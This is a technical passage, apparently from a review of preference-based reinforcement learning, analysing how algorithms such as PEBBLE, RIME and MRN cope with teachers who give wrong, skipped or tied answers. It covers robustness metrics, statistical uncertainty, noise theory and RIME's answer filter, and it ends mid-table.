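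Anyone choosing an algorithm for a short-sighted teacher needs the success rates with that teacher, which here are better for RIME. Retention instead measures how much of an algorithm's performance depends on correct answers, and it allows comparisons between tasks with different scales. MRN's retention from Oracle to Myopic is 0.97 on Walker, 0.77 on Quadruped and 0.62 on Hammer.

MRN again ranks ahead of PEBBLE on the equalized loss of accuracy, where lower is better. With the Myopic teacher on Hammer, RIME scores 0.53, MRN 0.87 and PEBBLE 1.38. PEBBLE has a higher success rate than MRN with that teacher, but it scores worse because the formula divides by the success rate with the oracle teacher, which is low for PEBBLE. This is a sensible way to credit high initial accuracy in classifiers, but when the teacher is certain to make mistakes, it gives weight to a success rate that the agent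 will never reach in practice.

The relative corruption error transfers even less well, because it makes sense only when the baseline reliably gets worse. With PEBBLE replacing AlexNet as the baseline, it works on Walker. PEBBLE loses 115 points of return there, MRN 31 and RIME 7, which gives MRN a relative drop of 0.27 and RIME one of 0.06. But on Hammer, PEBBLE's success rate rises by 10.9 points and RIME's by 14.6, and the formula gives RIME a relative drop of 1.33. That would normally mean that RIME lost a third more than PEBBLE, but it gained more.

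### Scores over a range of error rates

A test at one error rate can't show where performance breaks down. *RIME* includes a series of tests that raise the share of flipped answers from 10% to 30% while keeping the feedback budget fixed, again with five runs per setting. The last two columns of this table are new calculations from the published averages. The threshold is the error rate at which the result falls below 80% of its value at a 10% error rate (ε = 0.1).

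| Task | Algorithm | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Area score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 | 754 | 0.225 |
| Walker | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 | 490 | 0.158 |
| Quadruped | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 | 350 | 0.205 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 | 190 | 0.148 |
| Button Press | RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.8 | 0.223 |
| Button Press | PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 0.126 |
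| Hammer | RIME | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 32.7 | 0.210 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 0.144 |

Both calculations join the three measured points with straight lines. For RIME on Walker, the 80% threshold is 727 (80% of 909). The return falls from 806 at ε = 0.2 to 493 at ε = 0.3, so the line crosses 727 at about ε = 0.225. The area score is (R(0.1) + 2 · R(0.2) + R(0.3)) / 4.

RIME's thresholds lie between 0.20 and 0.23 on all four tasks and PEBBLE's between 0.12 and 0.16, although the tasks differ widely in difficulty and scale. The threshold is therefore a convenient summary, and it shows that RIME keeps most of its performance until about a fifth of the answers are wrong. But it doesn't measure performance at higher error rates. At ε = 0.3, RIME's return on Quadruped is 117 and PEBBLE's is 125, and on Hammer RIME succeeds 1.8% of the time and PEBBLE 15.7%. RIME has the higher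 threshold and the larger area on both tasks, but neither score is a reason to prefer it when 30% of the answers are wrong and the budget can't grow.

The threshold also depends on the reference return. A threshold measured against the return at ε = 0.1 excludes any loss before that point. Using the oracle returns on Walker from the paper's other experiment instead lowers RIME's threshold only from 0.225 to 0.21, but PEBBLE's from 0.158 to 0.12. Random variation also makes the thresholds uncertain. RIME's return of 806 at ε = 0.2 has a standard error of 72, and lowering or raising the return by that amount puts the threshold at 0.20 or 0.24.

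Some curves have no clear threshold. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, trained agents on recorded behaviour and a fixed set of human preferences, and flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that weren't ties. One of the algorithms they tested, DPPO, uses preferences to train the policy directly, without a reward model. On a dataset from a hopping robot, it scored 108, 100, 29 and 55 as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. The 73% drop between 0% and 20% is the largest that the paper reports. But 55 is slightly more than half of 108, so DPPO falls below the 50% level at about ε = 0.17 and climbs back above it just before ε = 0.4. The extra errors presumably didn't help, and with eight runs per setting and large differences between runs, chance may account for part of the rebound.

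The original labels in this experiment come from people, so its zero point isn't an oracle either. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all the labels would bring the total to 26%. Retention in such an experiment measures the effect of the added errors, because the reference return already includes the effect of the human errors.

In theory, an algorithm could withstand far more random errors than these thresholds suggest. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that for an ideal classifier with c classes, accuracy on clean data drops by half when the share of uniformly wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 99.9% for 1,000 classes. A comparison of two segments has only two possible winners, so the limit is 50%, the point at which random flips leave no information in the answers. PEBBLE's performance on these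 tasks drops sharply at less than a third of that rate, but unlike the ideal classifier, PEBBLE has to learn both a reward and a policy from a limited number of answers.

### When retention misleads

An agent that ignored its teacher altogether would have a retention of 1. Weak algorithms come close to this, because they have little to lose. On Quadruped, PEBBLE keeps 43% of its return as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and RIME keeps 24%, but they end up almost level. Part of the return at that point may not come from learning, since some tasks give a little reward to an agent that barely moves. Agarwal and colleagues describe a common remedy for scores in general, which is to measure them from the level of a random agent instead of from zero. Applied to retention, it gives

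adjusted retention = (R_k − R_random) / (R_O − R_random)

If a random agent earned 100 on Quadruped (an invented figure), RIME's retention would fall from 0.24 to 0.04 and PEBBLE's from 0.43 to 0.13, meaning that very little of what either algorithm had learned would remain.

A retention above 1 may mean that the teacher's errors helped learning. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that ties and skipped answers raised returns above the oracle's on Quadruped. More often, the likely cause is noise in the oracle's measured return, which is the denominator. If the true return is 50 in both conditions, but the oracle experiment produces 40 or 60 with equal probability, the retention is 1.25 or 0.83, which averages 1.04. The average is above 1 because dividing by a number that is too small raises the ratio more than dividing by one that is too large lowers it.

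The same effect works against whichever algorithm does best under the oracle. If that algorithm came first partly by luck, its denominator is too high, which makes its retention too low. This may have happened to MRN on Hammer. Its success rate fell from 67.2% under the oracle to 41.6% under the Myopic teacher, but it also fell to 44.1% under the Equal teacher, which never reverses a preference. A lucky oracle result would explain both drops.

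Button Press has the opposite problem. Under the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers, all three algorithms succeed in 99.6% to 100% of attempts, so every retention rounds to 1.00. The task was too easy with those teachers and that budget to show whether the algorithms differ in robustness. With 20% of the answers flipped, RIME succeeds in 92.2% of attempts on the same task and PEBBLE in 21.6%. A task is most informative when the oracle results are high but below the maximum, which an experimenter can often arrange by reducing the feedback budget.

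When an agent is scored can also affect the ratio. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers scored an agent by the best of several evaluations during training, and that this inflated results by more than the difference between the algorithms. In a robustness test, this would favour runs with a fallible teacher, which are often less stable and so have best scores further above their average.

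### How much of the difference is chance?

On Hammer under the oracle, MRN leads PEBBLE by 29.7 percentage points. The standard deviations, 39.9 for MRN and 45.0 for PEBBLE, are close to the largest possible for success rates between 0% and 100%, so most runs must have either nearly mastered the task or almost completely failed. With only five runs, each average depends heavily on how many happened to succeed.

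The standard error of an average, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. For the difference between two independent averages it is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(39.9²/5 + 45.0²/5) ≈ 27

The lead is therefore only 1.1 standard errors. A 95% interval based on Student's t runs from −32 to 92 points, so the results are compatible with a large advantage for either MRN or PEBBLE. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, each algorithm would need about 17 runs for the difference to reach two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would take about 32 runs each.

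Retention is less certain still, because it combines the errors of two averages:

standard error of retention ≈ retention × √((SE_k / R_k)² + (SE_O / R_O)²)

SE_k and SE_O are the standard errors of the two returns. On Hammer, going from the Oracle teacher to the Myopic one, the formula gives 1.29 ± 0.84 for PEBBLE and 0.62 ± 0.28 for MRN. The gap of 0.67 has a standard error of 0.89, so these runs don't show that either algorithm is more robust. The formula is also only approximate when the denominator is this uncertain. Whether five runs are enough depends on the task. On Walker, the same calculation gives much smaller standard errors, with 0.993 ± 0.002 for RIME and 0.87 ± 0.09 for PEBBLE.

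Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to report such intervals and to avoid labeling results "significant" or "not significant", because a difference that fails a significance test may still be real. Their reanalysis included six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of B-Pref's walking tasks. When they accounted for variation between runs, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on.

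Pooling results from many settings gives more statistical power if each setting adds independent evidence. Rajaram and colleagues compared their algorithm, SARA, with three others on six tasks at four error rates, and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 24 differences in score between SARA and each rival. This test ranks the differences by size and calculates how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. SARA scored higher than Preference Transformer, which fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, in 16 of the 24 comparisons, with a p-value of 0.0065. But the four comparisons on each task aren't independent, because they share the same recorded behaviour and mostly the same labels. Averaging them to get one difference per task leaves SARA ahead on five of the six tasks, with a p-value of 0.06. The same method gives p-values of 0.06 against DPPO and 0.03 against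 a version of Preference Transformer that drops the answers it fits worst. SARA is probably better on average over these conditions, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The test also compares scores rather than retention, and a quarter of the comparisons involve no added errors.

Large tables of results also increase the risk of false positives. The results in *RIME* for three algorithms, four tasks and four teachers allow 48 comparisons between pairs of algorithms. Even if there were no real differences, we would expect two or three comparisons to pass a test at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. The limit for each comparison would then be about 0.1%, and with five runs only very large or very consistent differences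 could meet it.

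## Why do wrong answers do more harm than skipped or tied ones?

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO with all six teachers on B-Pref's four tasks, repeating each combination of algorithm, teacher and task ten times. Two are walking tasks, Walker with a two-legged body and Quadruped with a four-legged one. In the other two, Button Press and Sweep Into, a robot arm has to push a button or sweep an object into a hole. PEBBLE's feedback budget was between 500 and 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO's was 1,000 or 2,000 on the walking tasks. Both algorithms began with reward-free exploration and chose their questions by the same rule.

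PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, training with Equal or Skip even gave better results than training with Oracle. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most settings, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks, but wrong answers also lowered its performance.

Lee and colleagues show these results as charts. Metcalf and colleagues later ran the same teachers and published the numbers. This table gives PEBBLE's normalised return at the largest budget they tried on each task:

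| Task (comparisons) | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (1,000) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Button Press (20,000) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into (20,000) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Metcalf and colleagues average the return over all of training, so both slow learning and a poor final result lower these values. Each value has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.09, so differences of a few hundredths are unreliable. The pattern is clearer across all 24 combinations of task and budget in their results, which include a running task called Cheetah. PEBBLE's average return was higher with Equal than with the oracle in 21 of the 24 combinations and lower in one. With Skip, it was higher in 17 and lower in six. With Mistake,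 it was higher in three and lower in 19.

Another of B-Pref's experiments suggests that ties can still be useful. On Quadruped, with 2,000 comparisons and the Equal teacher, asking about the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties than choosing pairs at random or for variety, but it also led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues expect that uncertain pairs are more informative.

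### What a flipped answer does to the reward model

A wrong answer reduces the better option's lead by twice as much as a skip or a tie, because it also cancels a correct answer. Suppose a teacher is asked to compare A and B 100 times, and A is clearly better. If the teacher skips ten of the questions, A wins by 90 to 0. If the teacher calls ten of them ties, and each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A wins by 95 to 5. Either way, A's lead is 90 instead of 100. If the teacher gets ten wrong, A wins by 90 to 10, a lead of only 80.

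The loss function also makes wrong answers more harmful than skipped or tied ones. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted gap, S_A − S_B, is P(A ≻ B) − y_A, and its size is how strongly a single answer pulls on that gap. If the model already scores A 3 higher than B, it gives A a probability of 95%. Another correct answer, for A, then pulls with a strength of 0.05, and a wrong answer, for B, pulls with 0.95, so one wrong answer offsets about 20 correct ones. A skipped question doesn't pull at all. A tie on this pair would pull with 0.45, but the Equal teacher reports ties only when the true rewards are close, and a good reward model already predicts a small gap for such pairs.

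With the oracle, nothing opposes the correct answers, and the gap keeps growing until training stops or the model's output reaches its limit. With the Mistake teacher, the correct and wrong answers balance at the gap of 2.2 that corresponds to a ratio of 90 to 10. For an otherwise perfect teacher with error rate ε, the best-fitting gap is

ln((1 − ε) / ε)

This falls from 2.2 at ε = 0.1 to 0.85 at ε = 0.3, and to 0 at ε = 0.5.

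A similar formula applies to teachers who are unsure to begin with. If a teacher would prefer A with probability P, and a share ε of the answers is then flipped at random, the probability of seeing an answer for A is

(1 − ε) · P + ε · (1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

As long as ε is below 0.5, a P above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so the flips don't change which segment wins more often. But they shrink the gaps between segments, and large gaps shrink most. With 10% flips, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.78, and a true gap of 5 looks like 2.1.

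The reward model can't match these proportions exactly, because the gaps between its scores have to add up. If A is better than B and B is better than C, matching the Mistake teacher's answers would require a gap of 2.2 on each of the three pairs. But gaps of 2.2 between A and B and between B and C would put A ahead of C by 4.4. With equally many answers on each pair, the loss is lowest with gaps of about 1.6, 1.6 and 3.3, which still put A, B and C in the correct order.

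This also explains why label smoothing brought only marginal gains when Lee and colleagues tried it in five runs of PEBBLE on Walker, with 500 comparisons from the Mistake teacher. Smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 to make the reward model less confident. It lowers the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to 1.8 on every pair, without identifying which answers are wrong. On a pair with a predicted gap of 3, it weakens the pull of a wrong answer only from 0.95 to 0.90.

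### How many more answers does it take?

If random flips preserve the order, more answers should eventually make up for them. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a theorem by Angluin and Laird that gives a number of answers that is enough. Suppose a rule decides which segment in any pair is better, and a share ε of the teacher's answers is flipped. A rule that is wrong on a share R of all pairs then disagrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε) · R of the answers. With 10% flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the answers, and a rule that is wrong on 20% of pairs disagrees with 26%. With 40% flips, the figures are 40% and 44%, so the two rules are much harder to tell apart.

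The difference between two rules shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, while the random variation in a measured share shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. The number of answers therefore has to grow with the square of that factor. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives an error below a, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of answers is at least

2 · ln(2N / δ) / (a² · (1 − 2ε)²)

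where N is the number of candidate rules. The table uses a million candidates, a permitted error of 10% and a 5% risk of failure:

| Error rate | Answers needed, relative to ε = 0 | Answers sufficient in the example | Correct answers that 1,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 5,500 | 640 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 9,700 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 21,900 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 87,500 | 40 |

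The theorem assumes that the pairs come from one fixed distribution, that each answer is flipped independently with the same probability, and that one of the candidate rules is perfect. It also requires an upper bound on the error rate, which Diochnos shows how to estimate from the data. The number of candidates doesn't have to be finite, since a measure of the rules' complexity can replace ln(N).

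The absolute numbers are conservative, and Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/a instead of 1/a². The growth with the error rate is harder to avoid. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) derives the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² for a classification task with separable classes, and proves that no classifier can do better on that task.

The results of Metcalf and colleagues allow a rough check of this estimate. For each of PEBBLE's returns with the Mistake teacher, the next table gives the number of oracle answers that led to the same return, estimated by linear interpolation between the published oracle results. The last column gives the theorem's estimate of that number for a 10% error rate, which is 64% of the budget.

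| Task | Answers, 10% flipped | Normalised return | Oracle answers with the same return | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.76 | about 600 | 640 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.61 | about 300 | 320 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.26 | about 9,000 | 12,800 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.22 | about 7,000 | 6,400 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.57 | about 7,500 | 12,800 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.47 | about 5,000 | 6,400 |
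| Quadruped | 2,000 | 0.55 | 200 to 500 | 1,280 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 0.53 | about 200 | 640 |

The estimate fits Walker well and Sweep Into tolerably, given how noisy the returns are. The flips do more harm than it predicts on Button Press, and far more on Quadruped. PEBBLE's return on Quadruped was no higher with 2,000 answers, a tenth of them wrong, than with 500 correct ones. Random variation can't easily explain this, because with 2,000 answers from the oracle the return was 0.94, about five standard errors higher.

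The formula predicts a collapse at high error rates, whatever the algorithm. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports results consistent with this on four Quadruped tasks, with five runs per setting. As the share of wrong labels approached 50%, all the preference-based methods in the paper performed worse, and the lead of the paper's own method shrank.

### When the right answer is obvious

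The theorem covers a learner that searches through all candidate rules, but a neural network only takes a limited number of training steps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses that case for methods such as DPO, which train a language model directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred response. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero until the share of flipped labels is nearly 50%. If they overlap, the number of labels needed to withstand an error rate of ε grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors, and with the inverse square of the clusters' compactness.

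Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on two sets of preference data with up to half of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up to a higher error rate in the set whose cluster centres were 18.3 apart than in the set whose centres were 5.1 apart. On the same data, a version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters further and was more robust, while a smaller model did worse on both. So the same error rate can be harmless or serious depending on how well the learner already distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

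Something similar seems to hold for control tasks. Metcalf and colleagues improved PEBBLE's reward model by also training it to predict what happens next in the agent's recorded experience, which needs no answers from a teacher. On Walker with 500 comparisons, a tenth of them wrong, the better of their two versions raised the normalised return from 0.61 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for plain PEBBLE with 500 correct answers. When a model can identify similar behaviour, correct answers about one pair can offset a wrong answer about another.

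### Why an agent can lose more than a classifier

A wrong answer is difficult to outvote when there are few answers. PEBBLE rarely queries the same pair twice, so only answers about other pairs can outvote a wrong one, and a flexible network can fit the wrong answer separately from those. Each reward model in B-Pref has three layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights connecting two such layers, but the walking tasks provide at most 2,000 answers to determine those weights.

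The teacher also answers questions in batches. At the smallest budget Metcalf and colleagues tried, 50 comparisons, each batch has five questions. With a 10% error rate, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the first five answers is wrong. The agent then trains on the resulting reward model for 20,000 or 30,000 steps before the next batch. With 200 questions per batch, the share of wrong answers in the first batch will usually be close to 10%.

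Angluin and Laird's theorem assumes that wrong labels don't affect which examples come next, but a preference-trained agent produces its own examples. If an early mistake leads a four-legged robot to drag itself along on its side, most new segments will show it doing so. The teacher can then keep correctly picking the better way of dragging without ever seeing a normal step. The errors may still average out over the pairs the teacher judges, but those pairs never include the most useful ones.

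The policy makes this worse because, in seeking high predicted reward, it finds behaviour that the reward model overrates. A classifier's mistakes, by contrast, matter only as often as the affected cases occur. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat language model training as choosing among many candidates with imprecise scores. Beyond a certain point, pushing the predicted reward higher lowers the true reward. In their model, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and random errors change the size of the gain but not this form.

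However, their result depends on comparing every response once with every other response and scoring each by its share of wins, so that errors about any one response tend to cancel. A B-Pref agent does not get this cancellation, because a given segment will seldom appear in more than one question.

The measurements only partly support these arguments, which suggest that flips should do most harm at small budgets. On Button Press, PEBBLE's retention with the Mistake teacher falls from 0.79 with 20,000 comparisons to 0.57 with 2,500, as expected. On Quadruped, retention instead falls as comparisons are added, from 0.86 with 500 to 0.59 with 2,000. The extra comparisons raised the return from 0.56 to 0.94 with the oracle but only from 0.48 to 0.55 with Mistake. With 500 comparisons, PEBBLE had learned too little from either teacher for the flips to lower its return much.

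We can't tell from the returns alone whether the damage on Quadruped comes from the reward model or from the agent's unstable training. Lee and colleagues note that SAC, the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside PEBBLE, performs poorly when the reward keeps changing, and that PPO does better. PrefPPO did lose less on Quadruped, with a normalised return of 1.1 under the oracle and 0.89 under Mistake. One way to separate the causes is to freeze the finished reward model and train a new agent on it. Metcalf and colleagues did this, but discuss only the oracle results.

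### Errors that more answers do not correct

Ties and skips both do little harm in B-Pref, but they affect the reward model differently. A tie pulls the predicted rewards of two segments together, so the model learns something about the size of the gap between them. The oracle must pick a winner even when the segments differ by a hundredth of a point, and the loss then pushes their predicted rewards apart without limit. This may be why PEBBLE usually did better with the Equal teacher than with the oracle, although Lee and colleagues offer no explanation. A skip removes a pair without contradicting anything, but it changes which behaviour the reward model learns about. Since B-Pref's Skip teacher passes over pairs of poor segments, the model learns less about which failures are worse, and more answers from the same teacher won't correct this.

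Stoc's errors average out as Mistake's do, because Stoc is more likely to pick the better segment than the worse one on every pair. Diochnos calls this Massart noise, meaning that the error rate may vary from case to case, for example because some are harder to judge, but stays below one half. Stoc's errors also fall mainly on close pairs, where the wrong segment has only slightly less return. This fits the milder losses on three of the four tasks in the first table, though not the loss on Quadruped.

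The Myopic teacher's errors don't average out. In the earlier example, this teacher always preferred the robot that got up late, with a total reward of 11, to the one that walked and then fell, with 14. The reward model adds up the steps with equal weight and has no information about their position, so it can only fit this answer by assigning reward differently, for instance by valuing getting up at least 3 points more than falling down. A thousand more answers would reinforce this mistaken reward. The learner can't detect the problem, because an oracle whose true reward favoured late steps would give the same answers.

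But an error that never averages out can still be small. On Quadruped, PEBBLE's return with the Myopic teacher rose from 0.47 with 500 comparisons to 0.93 with 2,000, nearly matching the oracle. This is probably because the Myopic teacher makes fewer errors as the agent learns to walk steadily, while the Mistake teacher's error rate stays the same.

The kind of error a test uses therefore matters as much as the error rate. Methods that filter or correct suspicious answers, such as RIME, rely on the correct answers forming a consistent majority. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier methods of this kind got their good results with uniform random flips, the case in which every pair has such a majority.

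## How can a high return hide fragility?

SURF, RUNE and MRN all build on PEBBLE, and each was presented as a way to learn more from the same number of correct answers. *RIME* tested all four with teachers who flip between 10% and 30% of their answers. PEBBLE beat its three successors on all six tasks.

### From last place to first

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) ran the same four algorithms with an oracle teacher. The "Oracle" column gives each algorithm's normalised return, averaged over three walking and running tasks. The other columns give averages from *RIME* over five error rates, with ten runs at each. These averages are returns for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, and success percentages for the robot-arm tasks.

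| Algorithm | Oracle | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.55 | 211 | 341 | 126 | 42.6 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| MRN | 0.53 | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| RUNE | 0.49 | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| PEBBLE | 0.48 | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50.1 | 19.1 | 26.2 |
| RIME | – | 838 | 602 | 416 | 85.7 | 52.0 | 42.3 |

On Walker and Quadruped, flipping answers exactly reverses the ranking that the four older algorithms have with an oracle teacher. The evidence for the ranking with flipped answers is much stronger than the evidence for the oracle ranking. If the standard deviations in *RIME* cover all 50 runs, PEBBLE leads MRN with flipped answers by more than three standard errors on Walker, Quadruped and Hammer, but only by about one on Button Press and Sweep Into. Its lead over SURF on Walker is about 12 standard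 errors.

The oracle scores are closer together. Verma and Metcalf used five runs per task, and their reported variances imply standard deviations of about 0.14 for SURF and PEBBLE, twice the gap between the two scores. On their six robot-arm tasks, all four algorithms scored between 0.53 and 0.56. In *RIME*, MRN's oracle return on Walker was 914 and PEBBLE's was 877, a difference of 1.2 standard errors with five runs each. Liu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for MRN on Walker over ten runs with 100 answers, but in a separate test the algorithms' returns drew closer as the number of answers rose to 2,000. MRN therefore went from level or slightly ahead with an oracle to clearly behind with a teacher that makes errors.

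SURF's fall is harder to measure, because *RIME* did not run it with an oracle. Park and colleagues show SURF ahead of PEBBLE on Walker at every budget from 50 to 400 correct answers, most clearly at 50 and 100. Liu and colleagues found the two almost equal on the walking and running tasks. These experiments used fewer answers than the 500 or 1,000 in *RIME*, so they don't give an exact baseline for SURF's return of 211. But they give no reason to think SURF would earn less than a third of PEBBLE's return if the answers were correct.

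The averages also hide where the ranking of the algorithms changes. Some of the successors matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates but fell behind as the rate rose. Someone who expects one wrong answer in ten may reasonably choose a different algorithm from someone who expects three in ten.

### Why saving labels can multiply mistakes

*RIME* concludes that pursuing feedback efficiency makes algorithms rely too heavily on feedback quality. It doesn't test which component of each algorithm is responsible, but their designs suggest some explanations.

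SURF trains on four unanswered pairs for every answered one. It labels an unanswered pair only when its reward model is at least 99% confident, which corresponds to a predicted gap of at least 4.6 between the two segments. When the teacher flips 10% of the answers, the best-fitting gap on a single pair is only 2.2, or 90% confidence. A reward model that correctly allowed for the errors would therefore seldom reach the threshold, except on very unequal pairs. A model that often reaches it has probably fitted some wrong answers too closely, and training on its own predictions makes it even more confident.

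SURF also cuts random pieces of 45 to 55 steps out of 60-step segments and gives each piece the original answer. With an oracle, this variety helps the reward model generalise. But when the teacher errs, it turns one wrong answer into many slightly different examples with the same mistake, which makes it harder for the network to treat the mistake as an exception.

MRN uses every answer twice. After applying the usual loss, it simulates an update of the Q-function under the current reward model, checks how well the updated Q-function predicts the teacher's answers, and adjusts the reward model to improve those predictions. This second step can't expose a wrong answer, because it checks the predictions against that same answer. RUNE may suffer for a different reason, since contradictory answers could make its reward models disagree about places that aren't worth exploring, and its exploration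 bonus would send the agent there.

More efficient methods aren't always more fragile. Verma and Metcalf's algorithm, Hindsight PRIOR, gets its extra information from a world model, a network trained on the agent's own experience to predict the next state. It distributes each segment's predicted return over the steps in proportion to the world model's attention to each step. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Like the improved reward model of Metcalf and colleagues, it learns partly from data that the teacher's mistakes cannot directly corrupt.

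Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR only with PEBBLE in this test, because PEBBLE had performed about as well as the other algorithms when the answers were correct. The results in *RIME* show that performance with correct answers is an unreliable basis for choosing a baseline for a robustness test. The choice probably did no harm here, since PEBBLE seems to be the most robust of the four.

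### How RIME filters answers

RIME is PEBBLE with a filter for suspicious answers and a different start to training. The filter relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer is therefore more likely to be wrong if it strongly contradicts the prediction of a partly trained reward model.

1. Before the first question, the agent explores, and its only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This is the warm start.
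2. After each batch of answers, RIME measures how far every stored answer is from the reward model's prediction. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For a definite preference it is simply D = −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the teacher's choice.
3. RIME keeps answers for which D is below a lower threshold, which it recalculates as training proceeds.
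4. It flips answers for which D is above 3 · ln 10, or about 6.9. The model then gives the teacher's choice a probability of less than one in 1,000.
5. It leaves out the answers in between and refits the reward model to the rest. The omitted answers stay in storage and may pass the test later.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ. The model then gives the better segment a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so it gives the worse one at most 1 − e^(−ρ). For a wrong answer, therefore,

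D ≥ −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ at 0.3, the model gives the better segment a probability of at least 74%, and a wrong answer has a D of at least 1.35. Any threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 would separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. This works only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), which means the model already picks the right winner in every correctly answered pair. Above that value, the two ranges of D overlap, and the filter will discard some correct answers or keep some wrong ones.

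In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest divergence among the answers it used in the last update, and adds a margin:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5 · ρ + β · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training (this β is unrelated to SimTeacher's rationality constant). The margin makes the filter keep more answers at first, when the agent's behaviour is changing and the model may give correct answers a low probability. With 30% of the answers flipped, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker, so RIME ended up keeping an answer only if the model gave the teacher's choice a probability of at least 38%. On Button Press the threshold settled at 0.71, which raised that minimum to 49%.

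The warm start matters because a filter with a poor reward model will reject correct answers, and the model will then train on whatever the filter kept. The warm start also smooths the change from exploration to the learned reward. PEBBLE resets the Q-function at this point, and the new one has to learn from a reward model that wrong answers have already distorted. *RIME* proves that an average reward error of δ per step can make the Q-function wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), or 100 · δ when the discount factor γ has its usual value of 0.99.

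On Walker, with 1,000 answers and 30% of them wrong, PEBBLE's return was 431. Adding only the warm start raised it to 483, and adding only the filter raised it to 457, but adding both raised it to 741. On Button Press, with 20,000 answers, most of the gain came from the filter, which raised the success rate from 22% to 65%. Adding the warm start then raised it to 80%. How the threshold moves also matters. Of the five fixed thresholds tested on Walker, four gave lower returns than PEBBLE with no filter.

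### A budget that grows with the error rate

The averages in *RIME* combine results from different feedback budgets. On five of the six tasks, every algorithm got twice as many answers once the error rate reached 20%, for example 1,000 instead of 500 on Walker. On Hammer, the budget rose from 20,000 to 40,000, and then to 80,000 at an error rate of 30%. Algorithms tested at the same error rate had equal budgets, so the comparison between them is fair. But a curve or an average over error rates mixes the harm from wrong answers with the benefit of having more answers.

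The area scores came from RIME's fixed-budget results, which show how much the extra answers matter. In this table, "share kept" is the algorithm's result at ε = 0.3 divided by its result at ε = 0.1 with the smaller budget, calculated here from the published averages.

| Task | Budget, smaller and larger | Result at ε = 0.3, smaller | Result at ε = 0.3, larger | Share kept, smaller | Share kept, larger |
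|---|---|---|---|---|---|
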